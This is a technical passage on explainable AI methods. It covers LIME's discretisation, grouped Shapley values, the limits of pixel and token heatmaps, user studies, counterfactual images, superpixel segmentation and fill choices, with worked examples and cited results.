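LIME changes the encoding even when the engineer doesn't. By default, it divides each numeric feature into four ranges that each hold a quarter of the rows. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, separate the conversion into two steps. LIME first replaces each number with its range, then replaces the range with a bit that is 1 if the row lies in the same range as the row being explained and 0 otherwise.

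Both steps lose information. The first makes incomes of £21,000 and £29,000 identical if they fall in the same range. The second records only whether a value falls in the same range as the row being explained, so all the other ranges become identical to each other. With two columns of three ranges each, the first step leaves nine possible combinations, and the second, which keeps one bit per column, leaves four.

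Suppose a model adds 3 risk points for an income below £20,000, subtracts 3 for one above £40,000 and adds nothing in between. An applicant earns £30,000. LIME compares the middle range with everything outside it. If its sample contains equally many low and high incomes, the average contribution outside the range is 0, so income gets a weight of 0, and she can't tell from the explanation that an income above £40,000 would lower her risk score. If the sample contains three low incomes for every high one, the outside average is 1.5 and the weight becomes −1.5, even though the applicant and the model are the same.

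Sokol and Flach derive this dependence for a linear surrogate fitted by ordinary least squares. The weights depend on how many sampled rows fall into the boxes that share a range with the explained row, and on the model's average score in those boxes. Someone can therefore change an explanation by moving the edges of the ranges or adding rows to the sample. Cutting a column into more than three ranges may bring little benefit, because the second step merges all but one of them back together.

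To turn a 0 back into a number, LIME randomly picks one of the other ranges, then draws from a bell curve fitted to the data in that range and cut off at the range's edges. For tables, Sokol and colleagues recommend drawing complete rows first, running the model on them, and then converting them to bits. This removes the randomness introduced by turning bits back into numbers, because that step is no longer needed. But the sampler then has to be designed to stay near the explained row, whereas sampling bits keeps LIME close to it automatically.

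### Ranges from a decision tree

Sokol and Flach mainly propose letting a decision tree both choose the ranges and serve as the surrogate. A tree places edges where the model's predictions change, whereas quartiles depend only on how the column's values are distributed, so their edges may fall where the predictions stay the same. In the income example, the tree would cut at £20,000 and £40,000, and the applicant could see what happens on either side of her range. Unlike a linear surrogate, a tree can also represent effects that depend on a combination of columns, such as the loan model's 2 extra points.

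Sokol and Flach compared trees with quartile ranges as ways of dividing data into boxes, using four public tables on wines, breast tumours, house prices and diabetes. They measured how similar the outcomes were within each box. On the house prices, a tree with 80 boxes did better than quartile ranges with 441. On the diabetes data, a tree needed 224 boxes to beat quartile ranges with 428.

The comparison favours trees, because a tree's boxes are set to make the outcomes in each one similar, while quartiles are set without using the outcomes. Sokol and Flach also scored the trees on their training data, and used the recorded outcomes in place of a model's predictions. The results still support taking the predictions into account when setting ranges. They don't show that people find the tree's ranges easier to understand, and an edge at £31,270 may puzzle an applicant more than a round number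 would.

### Group first or add up afterwards?

The simplest remedy for indicator columns is to switch them together as a single unit, which also worked for degree and schooling. The loan model then has two units again, and the values return to 3 for debt and 2 for the missed payment. All three versions of the model give this result, because no applicant has debt that is both high and low. Amoukou and colleagues prove that grouping always recovers the value of the original column.

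Many people instead compute a value for every indicator and add up the values, as Hwang and colleagues did for race. In the loan example, that gives debt 10/3 instead of 3. The difference comes from the last two orders in the first table, where the missed payment is added between the two debt columns, which grouping doesn't allow. Averaging over only the first four orders gives 1.5 for each debt column and 2 for the missed payment, so debt's total is 3 again.

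Game theorists call this restricted average the Owen value. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that, under marginal replacement, the Owen values of a category's indicators add up to the Shapley value of the original column. The paper calls adding up the indicators' ordinary Shapley values a "common misconception".

The shortcut does work for some models. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove that grouping and adding up give the same result if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. If the loan model gave no extra points for the combination, both methods would give debt 2 and the missed payment 1. Jullum and colleagues note that real problems rarely meet these conditions. Users can easily miss this because Seldon's software documentation presents grouping and summing as alternatives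 and reports that they give the same results in its example.

A third route is to treat the encoding as part of the model and explain the two together, as with principal components. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* does this for columns such as race and occupation. In the loan example, this method gives 3 and 2, the same as grouping.

Grouping can also combine different features, not just the columns of a one-hot encoding. Jullum and colleagues explained a car insurance model by grouping its 23 columns into personal information, driving record and details of the car. One driver's high predicted risk came mainly from his driving record, which included a revoked licence. Grouping also greatly reduces the computation, since going from 50 columns to 5 groups cuts the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. But the driver no longer learns how much the revoked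 licence mattered, and Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single correct way to form the groups.

All of these remedies require knowing which columns belong together. The names "debt high" and "debt low" make this obvious. If the bank had published them as V7 and V12, an outsider could still notice that exactly one of them is 1 in every row, but a category with 15 indicators among a hundred unnamed columns would be much harder to find.

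Grouping doesn't help with rounded ages, because a range is already a single column and the exact age is gone. The explainer should instead receive the values that the model receives in real use, and an auditor needs access to the data before the vendor prepares them. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover such preparation. Sarpong and Commey include it in a checklist for reporting attributions, along with what counts as a feature and how columns were grouped. Patel recommends that people who compare LIME explanations check whether its automatic ranges were switched on. Patel also recommends that anyone who reports an effect of encoding report how much the attributions vary when the explainer is run again with nothing changed. In Patel's tests with the automatic ranges switched off, dividing age into five or ten ranges changed LIME's attribution for age no more than a second run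 did.

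## What is lost when an explainer scores single pixels, tokens or time points?

An age column in a table still represents age after its values are rounded to the nearest decade. Photographs, texts and sensor signals have no named columns, but an explainer can still score their individual entries. Heatmaps usually display these scores, and they can colour words and sensor readings as well as pixels.

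### A husky and a flute

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heatmaps for the same photograph of a husky, one explaining the label "husky" and the other the label "flute". The two are nearly identical, so the colour on the dog's snout and paw in the "husky" heatmap is little evidence that the network is working properly. Rudin concludes that a heatmap shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them.

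Heatmaps tend to highlight edges, which is one reason the maps for different labels look alike. Rudin objects to the habit of publishing only the heatmap for the correct label, because the maps could be identical for every label even if the model were always wrong.

The SHAP values for two labels, such as "husky" and "flute", can't be identical if one label's score is further from its baseline than the other's, because each label's values add up to the gap between its score and its baseline. But stretching each heatmap over the full range of colours hides these totals. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes heatmaps that explain one label from heatmaps that contrast it with another. A map for "husky rather than flute" would remove the evidence that the two labels share, but it would still show only locations.

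Two models can compute different things and still get the same pixel scores. Suppose a picture has two pixels, each black (0) or white (1). Model A scores 2 if both pixels are white and 0 otherwise, while model B scores 1 for each white pixel. For a picture with two white pixels and a black baseline, SHAP gives each pixel 1 point under both models. Yet A detects a pattern and B measures brightness, so their outputs differ as soon as one pixel turns black. Scores for two columns of a table can hide a combination in the same way, as they did in the loan model, but the applicant still learns that debt and a missed payment mattered, while someone reading the pixel scores learns only that two places mattered.

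Even a pixel's position has no lasting meaning. Suppose a model scores a row of five pixels by the brightness of the brightest one. For the row 0 0 1 0 0, SHAP gives the third pixel 1 point. If the camera moves slightly and the row becomes 0 0 0 1 0, the point goes to the fourth pixel. A person would say that nothing important has changed, but each position now holds what its neighbor held before, as if a table's columns had shifted and put each applicant's age under income.

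### "Not bad"

Most words mean something on their own, but what they contribute to a text depends on the words around them. Imagine a model of film reviews that scores "bad" at −2, "good" at +2 and "not" at 0, but also recognises that "not bad" is mild praise (+1) and "not good" mild criticism (−1). If the explainer removes words by deleting them, the SHAP values are:

| Phrase | Score | "not" | "bad" or "good" |
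|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | +1 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| not good | −1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

The value of −0.5 for "bad" averages its effect when it is added first (−2) and its effect when "not" is already there (+1), so it describes neither situation. The values for "not" cancel out across the two reviews. Averaging their absolute sizes, as is done for table columns, would show that "not" matters, but not that it reverses the meaning of the next word.

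Most readers will hardly notice the problem, because they know how "not" changes the meaning of "bad" and assume that the model handles it the same way. But the scores would look much the same for a model that had merely memorised the two phrases.

Many language models also split rare words into fragments. If a model receives "tachycardia" in three pieces, the explainer scores each piece separately, and the reader has to add up the scores or ignore them.

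### "Timestep 47"

With a sensor signal, readers usually have less knowledge to fall back on. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out that clinicians may struggle to reason about "timestep 47" but can relate to the "onset of tachycardia", an abnormally fast heartbeat. They distinguish structural opacity, where people can't follow how a model computes its output, from semantic opacity, where people can't express the model's steps in the variables that experts in the field use.

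A model can have weights that anyone can read and still be semantically opaque, like the linear model of V1 to V28.

De Felice and colleagues use the example of an engineer who monitors a machine's temperature and thinks about overheating, thermal stress (how much heat the machine has accumulated) and wear. Suppose the machine runs 3, 4 and 5 degrees above its limit in hours 47, 48 and 49, and the model raises an alarm. It might do so because the total excess has reached 10 degrees, or because the temperature has been too high for three hours in a row. Under either rule, all three readings are needed. If SHAP replaces a removed reading with the limit itself, each hour gets a third of the credit in both cases. The engineer can't tell from this whether an hour's pause after hour 48 would have prevented the alarm, as it would under the second rule but not the first.

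De Felice and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations address only structural opacity and leave users to connect the result to their own concepts, with no guarantee that a connection exists. They accept that such explanations can suggest hypotheses and help to find spurious correlations. They also object that a post-hoc method can't guarantee that it has found what the model uses, but they say this problem doesn't depend on how interpretable the inputs are, so it applies to tables too. The possible lack of a connection to users' concepts is the part of their argument specific to raw inputs.

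In hospital time series, a single reading such as "heart rate at hour 31" means something to a doctor, but there are many of them. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, used intensive-care records with up to 135 variables over 48 hours, or 6,480 cells if each variable has one cell per hour. They argue that scores for single cells don't show how long an episode lasted or which variables changed together, and that nothing in them carries over to the next patient.

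Yeo and colleagues compared such scores with patterns extracted from inside the model, each covering certain variables over a stretch of time. A language model wrote one explanation from the highest-scoring cells and another from the patterns, and four clinicians compared 50 pairs of these explanations. By majority vote, the explanations from patterns did better on reasoning with clinical concepts and on usefulness for action, while the two kinds nearly tied on faithfulness. But a language model had also given the patterns descriptive labels. Without the labels, the patterns no longer clearly beat the single cells, so much of their advantage came from the labels.

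### Testing a guess about a heatmap

People tend to supply the meaning that a heatmap lacks. If colour covers the fatty part of a liver, a clinician who knows about fatty liver disease may conclude that the model has learned to recognise it. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* offers a way to check for a semantic match between such guesses and the model's explanations.

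The first step is to write the guess as a rule of the form "if A, then B". A defines which cases the rule covers, and B describes what their explanations should look like. For a model that classifies road scenes as safe or dangerous, A could be "the picture contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing", and B "at least 80 per cent of the attribution lies on the crossing". Someone has to mark the crossings in the pictures before this rule can be checked.

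Counting how often B holds would be the simplest test, but it treats 79 per cent as a failure and 81 per cent as a success. The researchers therefore choose a reference case that satisfies the rule and measure how far other explanations are from its explanation $e_c$. The distance $d$ should include only what the rule is about, such as the share of attribution on the crossing. They calculate two numbers:

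- **Coherence** is the median distance, $\operatorname{median}_i\, d(e_i,e_c)$, where $e_i$ is the explanation of case $i$. A small value means that most explanations resemble the reference.
- **Discrimination** is the AUROC, on a scale from 0 to 1, for using closeness to the reference to predict which cases satisfy the rule.

They first tried the test on an artificial table in which the effect of one column, $x_1$, changes direction depending on a yes-or-no column, $x_3$. The rule was that $x_1$ gets a positive SHAP value when $x_1$ is negative and $x_3$ is 0. Discrimination was 0.99, but the median distance was 0.20, partly because the distance included a third column unrelated to the rule. Without that column, the median distance fell to 0.09 and discrimination to 0.92. The fall in distance shows how much the result depends on the choice of distance, but it isn't evidence by itself, since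 leaving out a column can never increase a Euclidean distance.

In a test on artificial pictures of coloured shapes, a network had to decide whether the only red shape was big or small compared with the others, and was right 91.5 per cent of the time. SHAP gave the red shape little of the attribution. Even the red, largest and smallest shapes together, which determine the right answer, tended to get less than half. The researchers conclude that the network relied on spurious correlations. They may be right, but SHAP could also have spread credit over background pixels that the network hardly used. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because, as the researchers acknowledge, it assumes that the explanations are reasonably faithful.

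For a network that detected vehicles in ordinary photographs, the median distance was about 0.45 both from references with at least 90 per cent of the attribution on the object and from references with less than 10 per cent. A typical photograph therefore had roughly half its attribution inside the object's bounding box. The researchers take this as a sign that the network concentrates on the objects, but an even heatmap would give the same result if the boxes covered half of each picture.

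In the test on text, the researchers knew which bias to look for, because they had trained one question-answering model only on passages whose first sentence contained the answer and another on passages with answers throughout. They added up the SHAP values of the tokens in each sentence. The opening sentence typically received about half of the total in the first model and about a tenth in the second, so the test exposed the first model's bias.

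In all three picture and text experiments, the meaning came from boxes and sentence boundaries the researchers added to the pixels and tokens. A successful test shows only that the attribution satisfies the stated rule. If 80 per cent of the attribution lies on zebra crossings, the model might be responding to the stripes, the white paint or the texture of the road.

### Do heatmaps help people?

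Locations are sometimes exactly what people need. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier that labelled an animal "wolf" if the bottom of the picture showed snow or a light background, and "husky" otherwise. They showed ten of its predictions to graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them. LIME's explanations helped the students notice the snow and distrust the classifier. The sample was small, and LIME scored superpixels rather than single pixels, but the finding has held up.

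In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeated the husky task, along with two other tasks, in a much larger study of 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants saw five pictures with the model's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without heatmaps. During training, some participants saw heatmaps, some saw none, and a control group saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the model.

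The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three rounds for two of the six methods. Grad-CAM derives a coarse heatmap from an inner layer of the network. SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and averages the result over noisy copies of the picture.

| Task | No heatmap | Control map | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased model | 61.6 | 58.6 | 82.5 | 74.0 |
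| Two families of leaves | 75.2 | 76.7 | 82.6 | 85.0 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 55.6 |

Heatmaps helped a great deal with the biased model and somewhat with the leaves. None of the six methods helped with the foxes, where half of the model's predictions were wrong.

Colin and colleagues suggest that in the fox task, people needed to know what the model used, and not only where it was. Knowing that a model uses the background is helpful if it relies on snow, but knowing that it uses the ears is much less helpful, because both foxes have ears and the model might be using their shape, size or colour. In support of this, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. The correlation was strong, but it comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. Standard measures of faithfulness didn't predict which heatmaps would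 help.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed two complications from this kind of study, people's familiarity with pictures and doubts about the explainer. It used artificial curves of 200 time points, each containing a peak or a valley 30 points long, and a simulated AI classified each curve by which of the two it contained. The rest of the curve rose and fell by similar amounts, so people needed the heatmap to find the right part, but the heatmap didn't show whether that part was a peak or a valley.

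Two hundred people each practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. Each person saw heatmaps that overlapped the correct region to one of four degrees.

| Overlap | Average accuracy | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even when the heatmap marked exactly the right place, the average obscures a split among the 51 people. Twenty-three got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many of the others did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Across all conditions, another 23 people described only the colours and never mentioned the curve.

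The rule was very simple, so real models should be harder to understand from such heatmaps. But the participants had no expertise to draw on, whereas a cardiologist reading a heart trace would have some. Baer and colleagues also had no group without heatmaps, so the study measures how much accurate locations help compared with inaccurate ones, not whether people do better with a heatmap than without one.

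Other recent studies measure something easier. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) showed people a heatmap and a partly hidden picture and asked them to name the object. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) used pictures with at least two different objects and asked which one the model was focusing on. People can do well on both tasks if the heatmap just covers the right object. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave enough information and made them trust the classification. Such ratings are weak evidence of understanding. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 37 per cent of the people shown the least accurate heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were barely better than guessing.

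Hospitals might hope to use heatmaps to catch individual mistakes. For example, a doctor who sees colour outside the lungs could overrule a diagnosis of pneumonia. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether misplaced colour is a sign of error. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and applied them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. There were many mistakes to catch, since between 47 and 66 per cent of the networks' reported findings were false alarms, depending on the network and site.

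For each heatmap, they divided the share of attribution inside the chest by the share of the picture that the chest covers. An even heatmap scores 1, which avoids the problem with large boxes in the vehicle photographs. They then measured how well this ratio separated correct findings from false alarms, and compared it with the model's own confidence. These are the AUROCs for one network with Grad-CAM, where 0.5 means no better than chance:

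| Where the X-rays came from | Heatmap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Adding the heatmap ratio to a confidence-based warning, adjusted at the training hospital, never raised the AUROC by more than about 0.01. In Hanoi it made the warning worse for this network, because false alarms had slightly more concentrated heatmaps at the training hospital and less concentrated ones in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues also tried LIME and SHAP on smaller samples, and the results shifted in the same direction between the two sites.

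No doctor judged the heatmaps in this test, and an experienced radiologist might notice something that a single ratio does not measure. But the heatmap would often draw her attention to the wrong place. On a set of Stanford findings, the hottest point of the better network's heatmap fell inside the diseased area 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 88.8 per cent for points chosen by radiologists.

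### The smallest change to a picture

Counterfactual explanations don't use heatmaps. But the same search that can be used to work out that a loan applicant needs an income of £45,000 usually produces an adversarial example when applied to a photograph. This is an image altered in a way that people can't see or make sense of but that causes the model to misclassify it.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that the two are solutions to the same problem. Given an input $x$ with the prediction $y$, both look for

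$$\arg\min_{x'}\; d(x,x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=y'\neq y ,$$

where $d$ is a distance and $y'$ the desired prediction.

The smallest change that alters an image model's prediction tends to be invisible. Take a picture of 256 by 256 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, and a linear model that gives every pixel a weight of +0.001 or −0.001. Suppose the score has to fall by 50 to change the prediction. Moving every pixel by one level in the right direction lowers the score by about 65, and nobody would notice. The Euclidean distance of this change is $\sqrt{65{,}536}=256$. Repainting a patch of 40 by 40 pixels by 50 levels, perhaps to remove a dog's collar, has a distance of $50\sqrt{1{,}600}=2{,}000$, so a search for the smallest change will select the invisible one over it. In a loan model with two columns, a change can't be spread over thousands of inputs, so at least one column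 has to move by an amount that the applicant can recognise.

Wachter and colleagues knew about the connection between counterfactuals and adversarial examples, and wrote that counterfactuals for natural images needed further research before people could rely on them. They suggested that adversarial researchers had used unsuitable distances, which favour small changes to many inputs, and that the altered pictures were not "possible worlds". Browne and Swift reject both explanations. Su and colleagues had shown that changing one pixel is often enough to cause a misclassification, and a single changed pixel is easy to see but explains nothing. Other researchers had printed adversarial pictures and photographed them, and the photographs still fooled the models, so such pictures can exist in the world. Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in what the changed inputs mean. People know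 what a higher income is, but they have no comparable way to understand a slightly brighter pixel in row 112.

Text falls between the two. The user-study instructions in *iFlip* (2026) give the example of changing "The movie was boring" to "The movie was great", which anyone can understand. In another example, the model's label for a sentence about a company's lower profits "this quarter" changes from Business to Sports when the phrase becomes "this sports quarter". Nobody would write the new sentence, but it shows that the model reacts strongly to the word "sports", which is more than a changed pixel would show.

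Even when features are readable, the smallest change isn't necessarily the best one. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 people preferred the nearest counterfactual in only 63.81 per cent of cases. People care about how hard a change would be for them. This disagreement about which advice is best can arise only when people understand the advice.

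Researchers have used generative models to make readable changes to pictures. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) defines a counterfactual as the smallest *semantically meaningful* change. This definition excludes adversarial noise but doesn't specify how to find such a change. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) use a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noisy pictures into realistic ones. They search for an adversarial change without altering the classifier, and pass the change through the diffusion model, which removes fine noise and leaves changes that look like edits to a photograph.

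A realistic counterfactual picture can still be misleading. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) note that a classifier's score has small irregularities even among realistic pictures, and a search for the nearest change can exploit them. The result looks natural but reveals a quirk near one picture rather than the classifier's general behaviour. Their method therefore trains a smoother copy of the classifier, searches on that copy, and checks the original's prediction. It also restricts changes to a few parts of the picture and looks for a second counterfactual that differs from the first. For a person classified as blond, one counterfactual darkens the hair and another adds a beard. The beard suggests that the classifier has confused hair colour with something else. Bender and colleagues also used such counterfactuals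 to retrain a model to rely less on spurious correlations, which improved its accuracy.

These repairs can make an explanation less faithful. An adversarial example is unreadable but faithful in one respect, since it does change the classifier's answer. If a classifier relies on fine texture that people can't see, a method that removes fine texture will hide this and show a visible change instead. Bender and colleagues therefore prefer an ugly counterfactual that reveals the right feature to a beautiful one that doesn't. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) goes further in the other direction by steering changes towards features that are causally relevant to the label. For a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow, this could produce a convincing change to the animal and leave the snow unchanged.

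## Can image segments, words and time windows take the place of columns?

An explainer can switch a patch of pixels, a word or a few seconds of signal on and off as one unit, as LIME does with superpixels, instead of scoring each entry separately. This cuts thousands of scores to a few dozen, but tables have advantages besides a short list of features. A column means something by itself, it means the same thing in every row, and its value can be replaced with one from another row, while a piece of a photograph may have none of these properties.

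### Cutting up a picture

SLIC, a common superpixel algorithm, describes each pixel by five numbers, three for its colour and two for its position, and assigns it to the nearest of several cluster centres. It measures distance as

$$D=\sqrt{d_c^2+\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2},$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ is the distance on the picture and $S$ is the initial spacing between centres. The user chooses $m$. A large $m$ produces compact, almost square patches that may cut an ear in half. A small $m$ produces patches that follow colour edges, so a brown ear may end up in the same patch as the brown sofa behind it. Quickshift, LIME's default algorithm, also groups pixels by colour and position, but gives the user no direct control over the number or size of the patches.

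Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, tested how much the algorithm matters. They trained a network to recognise malaria in pictures of blood cells, and it was right on 96 per cent of the test pictures. They marked the sign of infection by hand and compared the marked area with the most important superpixel in LIME's explanation. The table gives the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, averaged over 85 pictures.

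| Superpixel algorithm | Overlap with the marked area |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, adjusted settings | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 |

Adjusting Quickshift's settings alone raised the overlap from 0.52 to 0.89, most of the way to the best result. But Schallner and colleagues tuned every version except the default to maximise this overlap, so a user with a new problem and no marked areas should expect a lower overlap. A high overlap also shows only that LIME highlights the area a person would mark, and the network may have used something else. Schallner and colleagues expect the best-scoring version to do worse on large, uneven features, because it produces small patches of similar size.

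Colour is an even poorer guide to the structure of a scanned page. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME on a network that sorts scanned documents into 16 types, using invoices, budgets and forms as test cases. They compared superpixels with regular grids and with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text.

One test measured whether repeated runs ranked the regions in the same order (1 means identical rankings). An insertion test revealed regions from most to least important and averaged the network's score along the way, so a high number is good. A deletion test blacked out regions in the same order, so a low number is good.

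| Units | Agreement between runs | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Grid of 4 × 4 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and a 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The 4 × 4 grid gave the most stable explanations even though it ignores the page's content, so stability doesn't show that the units are meaningful. The grid has only 16 units, so LIME has few weights to estimate, and agreement fell steadily as the grid got finer.

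Text boxes did well on all three measures, and people can read what is in them. They also showed that the network was relying on identification codes printed on the pages, a known bias in this collection that superpixels often hid. An engineer who sees a large weight on a box containing one of these codes knows what to investigate, but she probably won't notice the code if it is spread over parts of three superpixels that also contain margins and table lines.

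A segmentation model can outline whole objects in a photograph, such as a dog and a sofa. Sokol and Flach write that using such a model, or asking the user to draw the segments, usually works better than grouping pixels into superpixels by edges. If the model also names the objects, an engineer can average the importance of "sofa" over many pictures. She can't do this with superpixel 17, because that number refers to a different region in each picture. However, the explanation can then only use objects that the segmentation model recognises. If a classifier relies on the texture of fur, the explanation can highlight the dog but can't show that the texture mattered.

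*LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets the user draw or upload an outline, then divides the areas inside and outside it into smaller pieces, so no piece crosses the line. It is designed for pictures that automatic segmentation handles badly, such as cars behind branches, zebras, noisy photographs, and X-rays in which neighbouring organs have almost the same brightness. An expert can make a lesion one unit and the hair across it another. But she has to do this for each picture, and her outlines reflect what she thinks is important. If she doesn't outline the ruler at the edge of the photograph, the explanation may never single it out.

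### Filling the gap

An explainer can remove an applicant's income by substituting another applicant's. Substitution works badly for photographs, because a patch from another picture might put part of a car door in the middle of a dog's face. Sokol and Flach's ideal is to cover the segment with another object or retouch it to match the background. Both methods are hard to automate and work mainly when each segment is a complete object. Most software paints the segment a single colour instead.

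The colour used to hide image segments can decide the result. Sokol and Flach used a photograph that a network classified as an Eskimo dog with 83 per cent probability, and hid all but one of its segments. When they painted each hidden segment in its own average colour, as they say LIME does, the probability fell only to 77 per cent. When they painted the hidden segments black, it fell to 9 per cent.

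Filling the hidden segments with average colours failed because it left a blurred but recognisable dog, with many of its edges intact. If hiding almost the whole picture lowers the model's output by only 6 percentage points, LIME has very little change to divide among the segments, and a very important segment can get a weight close to zero.

To see whether the dog example was typical, Sokol and Flach divided each of 100 ImageNet photographs into 5 to 40 segments. They hid random selections of segments using eight kinds of fill and measured how much the probability of the original class changed. Six fixed colours, including black, white and pink, had nearly the same effect, as did a random colour for each segment. Filling each segment with its own average colour changed the probability least, and this disadvantage grew with the number of segments because small segments are often nearly uniform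 already, so the fill hardly alters them.

Sokol and Flach conclude that explainers should avoid the average colour. That seems right, but a bigger fall in the score doesn't prove that another fill only removes information. A black patch hides what was there but also adds a sharp-edged shape that the network may react to, so the fall from 83 to 9 per cent may combine both effects. Segments that follow an object's outline closely can even make the object harder to remove, because a black patch in the shape of a dog preserves the dog's outline.

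The document experiment suggests that the added shapes can severely impair the network's ability to classify pages. With Quickshift, the network's score averaged 0.08 when the important regions appeared first and 0.07 when they disappeared first. The network apparently failed to recognise partly blackened pages whichever regions were visible. LIME's samples in that experiment had about half their regions blackened, so LIME was probably fitting its weights to the network's behaviour on pages that the network could no longer classify.

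Telnoff and colleagues also found that the insertion score fell from 0.76 to 0.18 when they added everything outside the text boxes as one extra unit that LIME could blacken. A page with a black background is unlike anything in an archive of scanned letters and invoices. Hryniewska and colleagues cite similar evidence from Rahnama and Boström, who found that the altered inputs LIME generates are distinctly different from the model's training data.

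Removing part of a picture causes fewer problems if the network was trained on incomplete pictures. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) builds on a collection of artificial birds in which some training pictures lack a beak, a tail or other parts. Removing a wing from such a bird leaves an ordinary picture with the background showing through. This is a good way to test explainers, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a finished model trained on complete photographs. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, receive a picture as a list of patches and can run with some missing, but one trained only on complete lists may still react to the gap.

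### Whole words

Words are more like columns than image segments are. A word such as "refund" means something by itself and means much the same thing from one document to the next. An explainer can also delete a word without putting anything in its place, because most text models accept inputs of different lengths.

A language model may receive a word such as "tachycardia" or a blood pressure reading such as "68/40" in several pieces. An explainer can delete these pieces together and give the whole word or reading one score. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tests whether this grouping makes explanations less accurate, for language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

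Delaunay ran four explainers, including LIME and SHAP, on 100 texts, first with words as units and then with fragments. The texts were 60 pairs of sentences, where the model had to decide whether one followed from the other, and 40 invented notes about emergency patients. Delaunay scored each explainer by deleting the units it ranked highest, from 1 to 50 per cent of the text, and averaging the fall in the probability of the model's answer. For one question about the sentence pairs, SHAP scored 0.658 with words and 0.662 with fragments. No explainer's score differed by more than 0.02 between words and fragments, across both kinds of text and two kinds of question.

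Explanations can therefore show readers whole words with almost no loss of accuracy, at least for this model. The model was small, with 0.8 billion parameters, and Delaunay didn't test how well people understood either version.

The method of removal made more difference. Some explainers put a placeholder where the word was, which keeps the other words in their positions. Delaunay took the rankings from the deletion experiment and tested them again with placeholders. These are the average falls in probability for the same question about sentence pairs:

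| Words removed first | Deleted | Replaced by a placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ranked by SHAP | 0.658 | 0.584 |
| Highest ranked by LIME | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| Random words | 0.195 | 0.297 |

When words are replaced with placeholders instead of deleted, removing the important words has less effect and removing random words has more. SHAP's lead over a random order shrinks from 0.46 to 0.29. Part of the loss arises because SHAP and LIME ranked words by deleting them, which gives deletion an advantage in the test. But that doesn't explain why replacing random words does more damage than deleting them, so the placeholder itself seems to disturb the model. Delaunay attributes this to models of this type never having encountered the placeholder in training, which makes it the textual equivalent of a black patch.

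Deleting a word can make a sentence ungrammatical or reverse its meaning. "The movie was good" becomes "The was good" without "movie", and "The movie was not good" becomes "The movie was good" without "not". The explainer treats both results as the original with one word missing. Delaunay mentions newer methods that use a language model to write a fluent alternative instead, but they need more computation, and the result can vary from run to run.

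One of the patient notes describes sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and a model gave a 98.7 per cent probability that the patient needed immediate care. Deleting any one word changed this probability by less than a percentage point, because the other signs of a stroke remained. Ranking the words by these individual deletions put "glasses" among the top five. SHAP also deletes words in groups, so it can detect signs that make up for each other's absence, and its top five were "slurred", "ambulance", "sudden", "emergency" and "droop".

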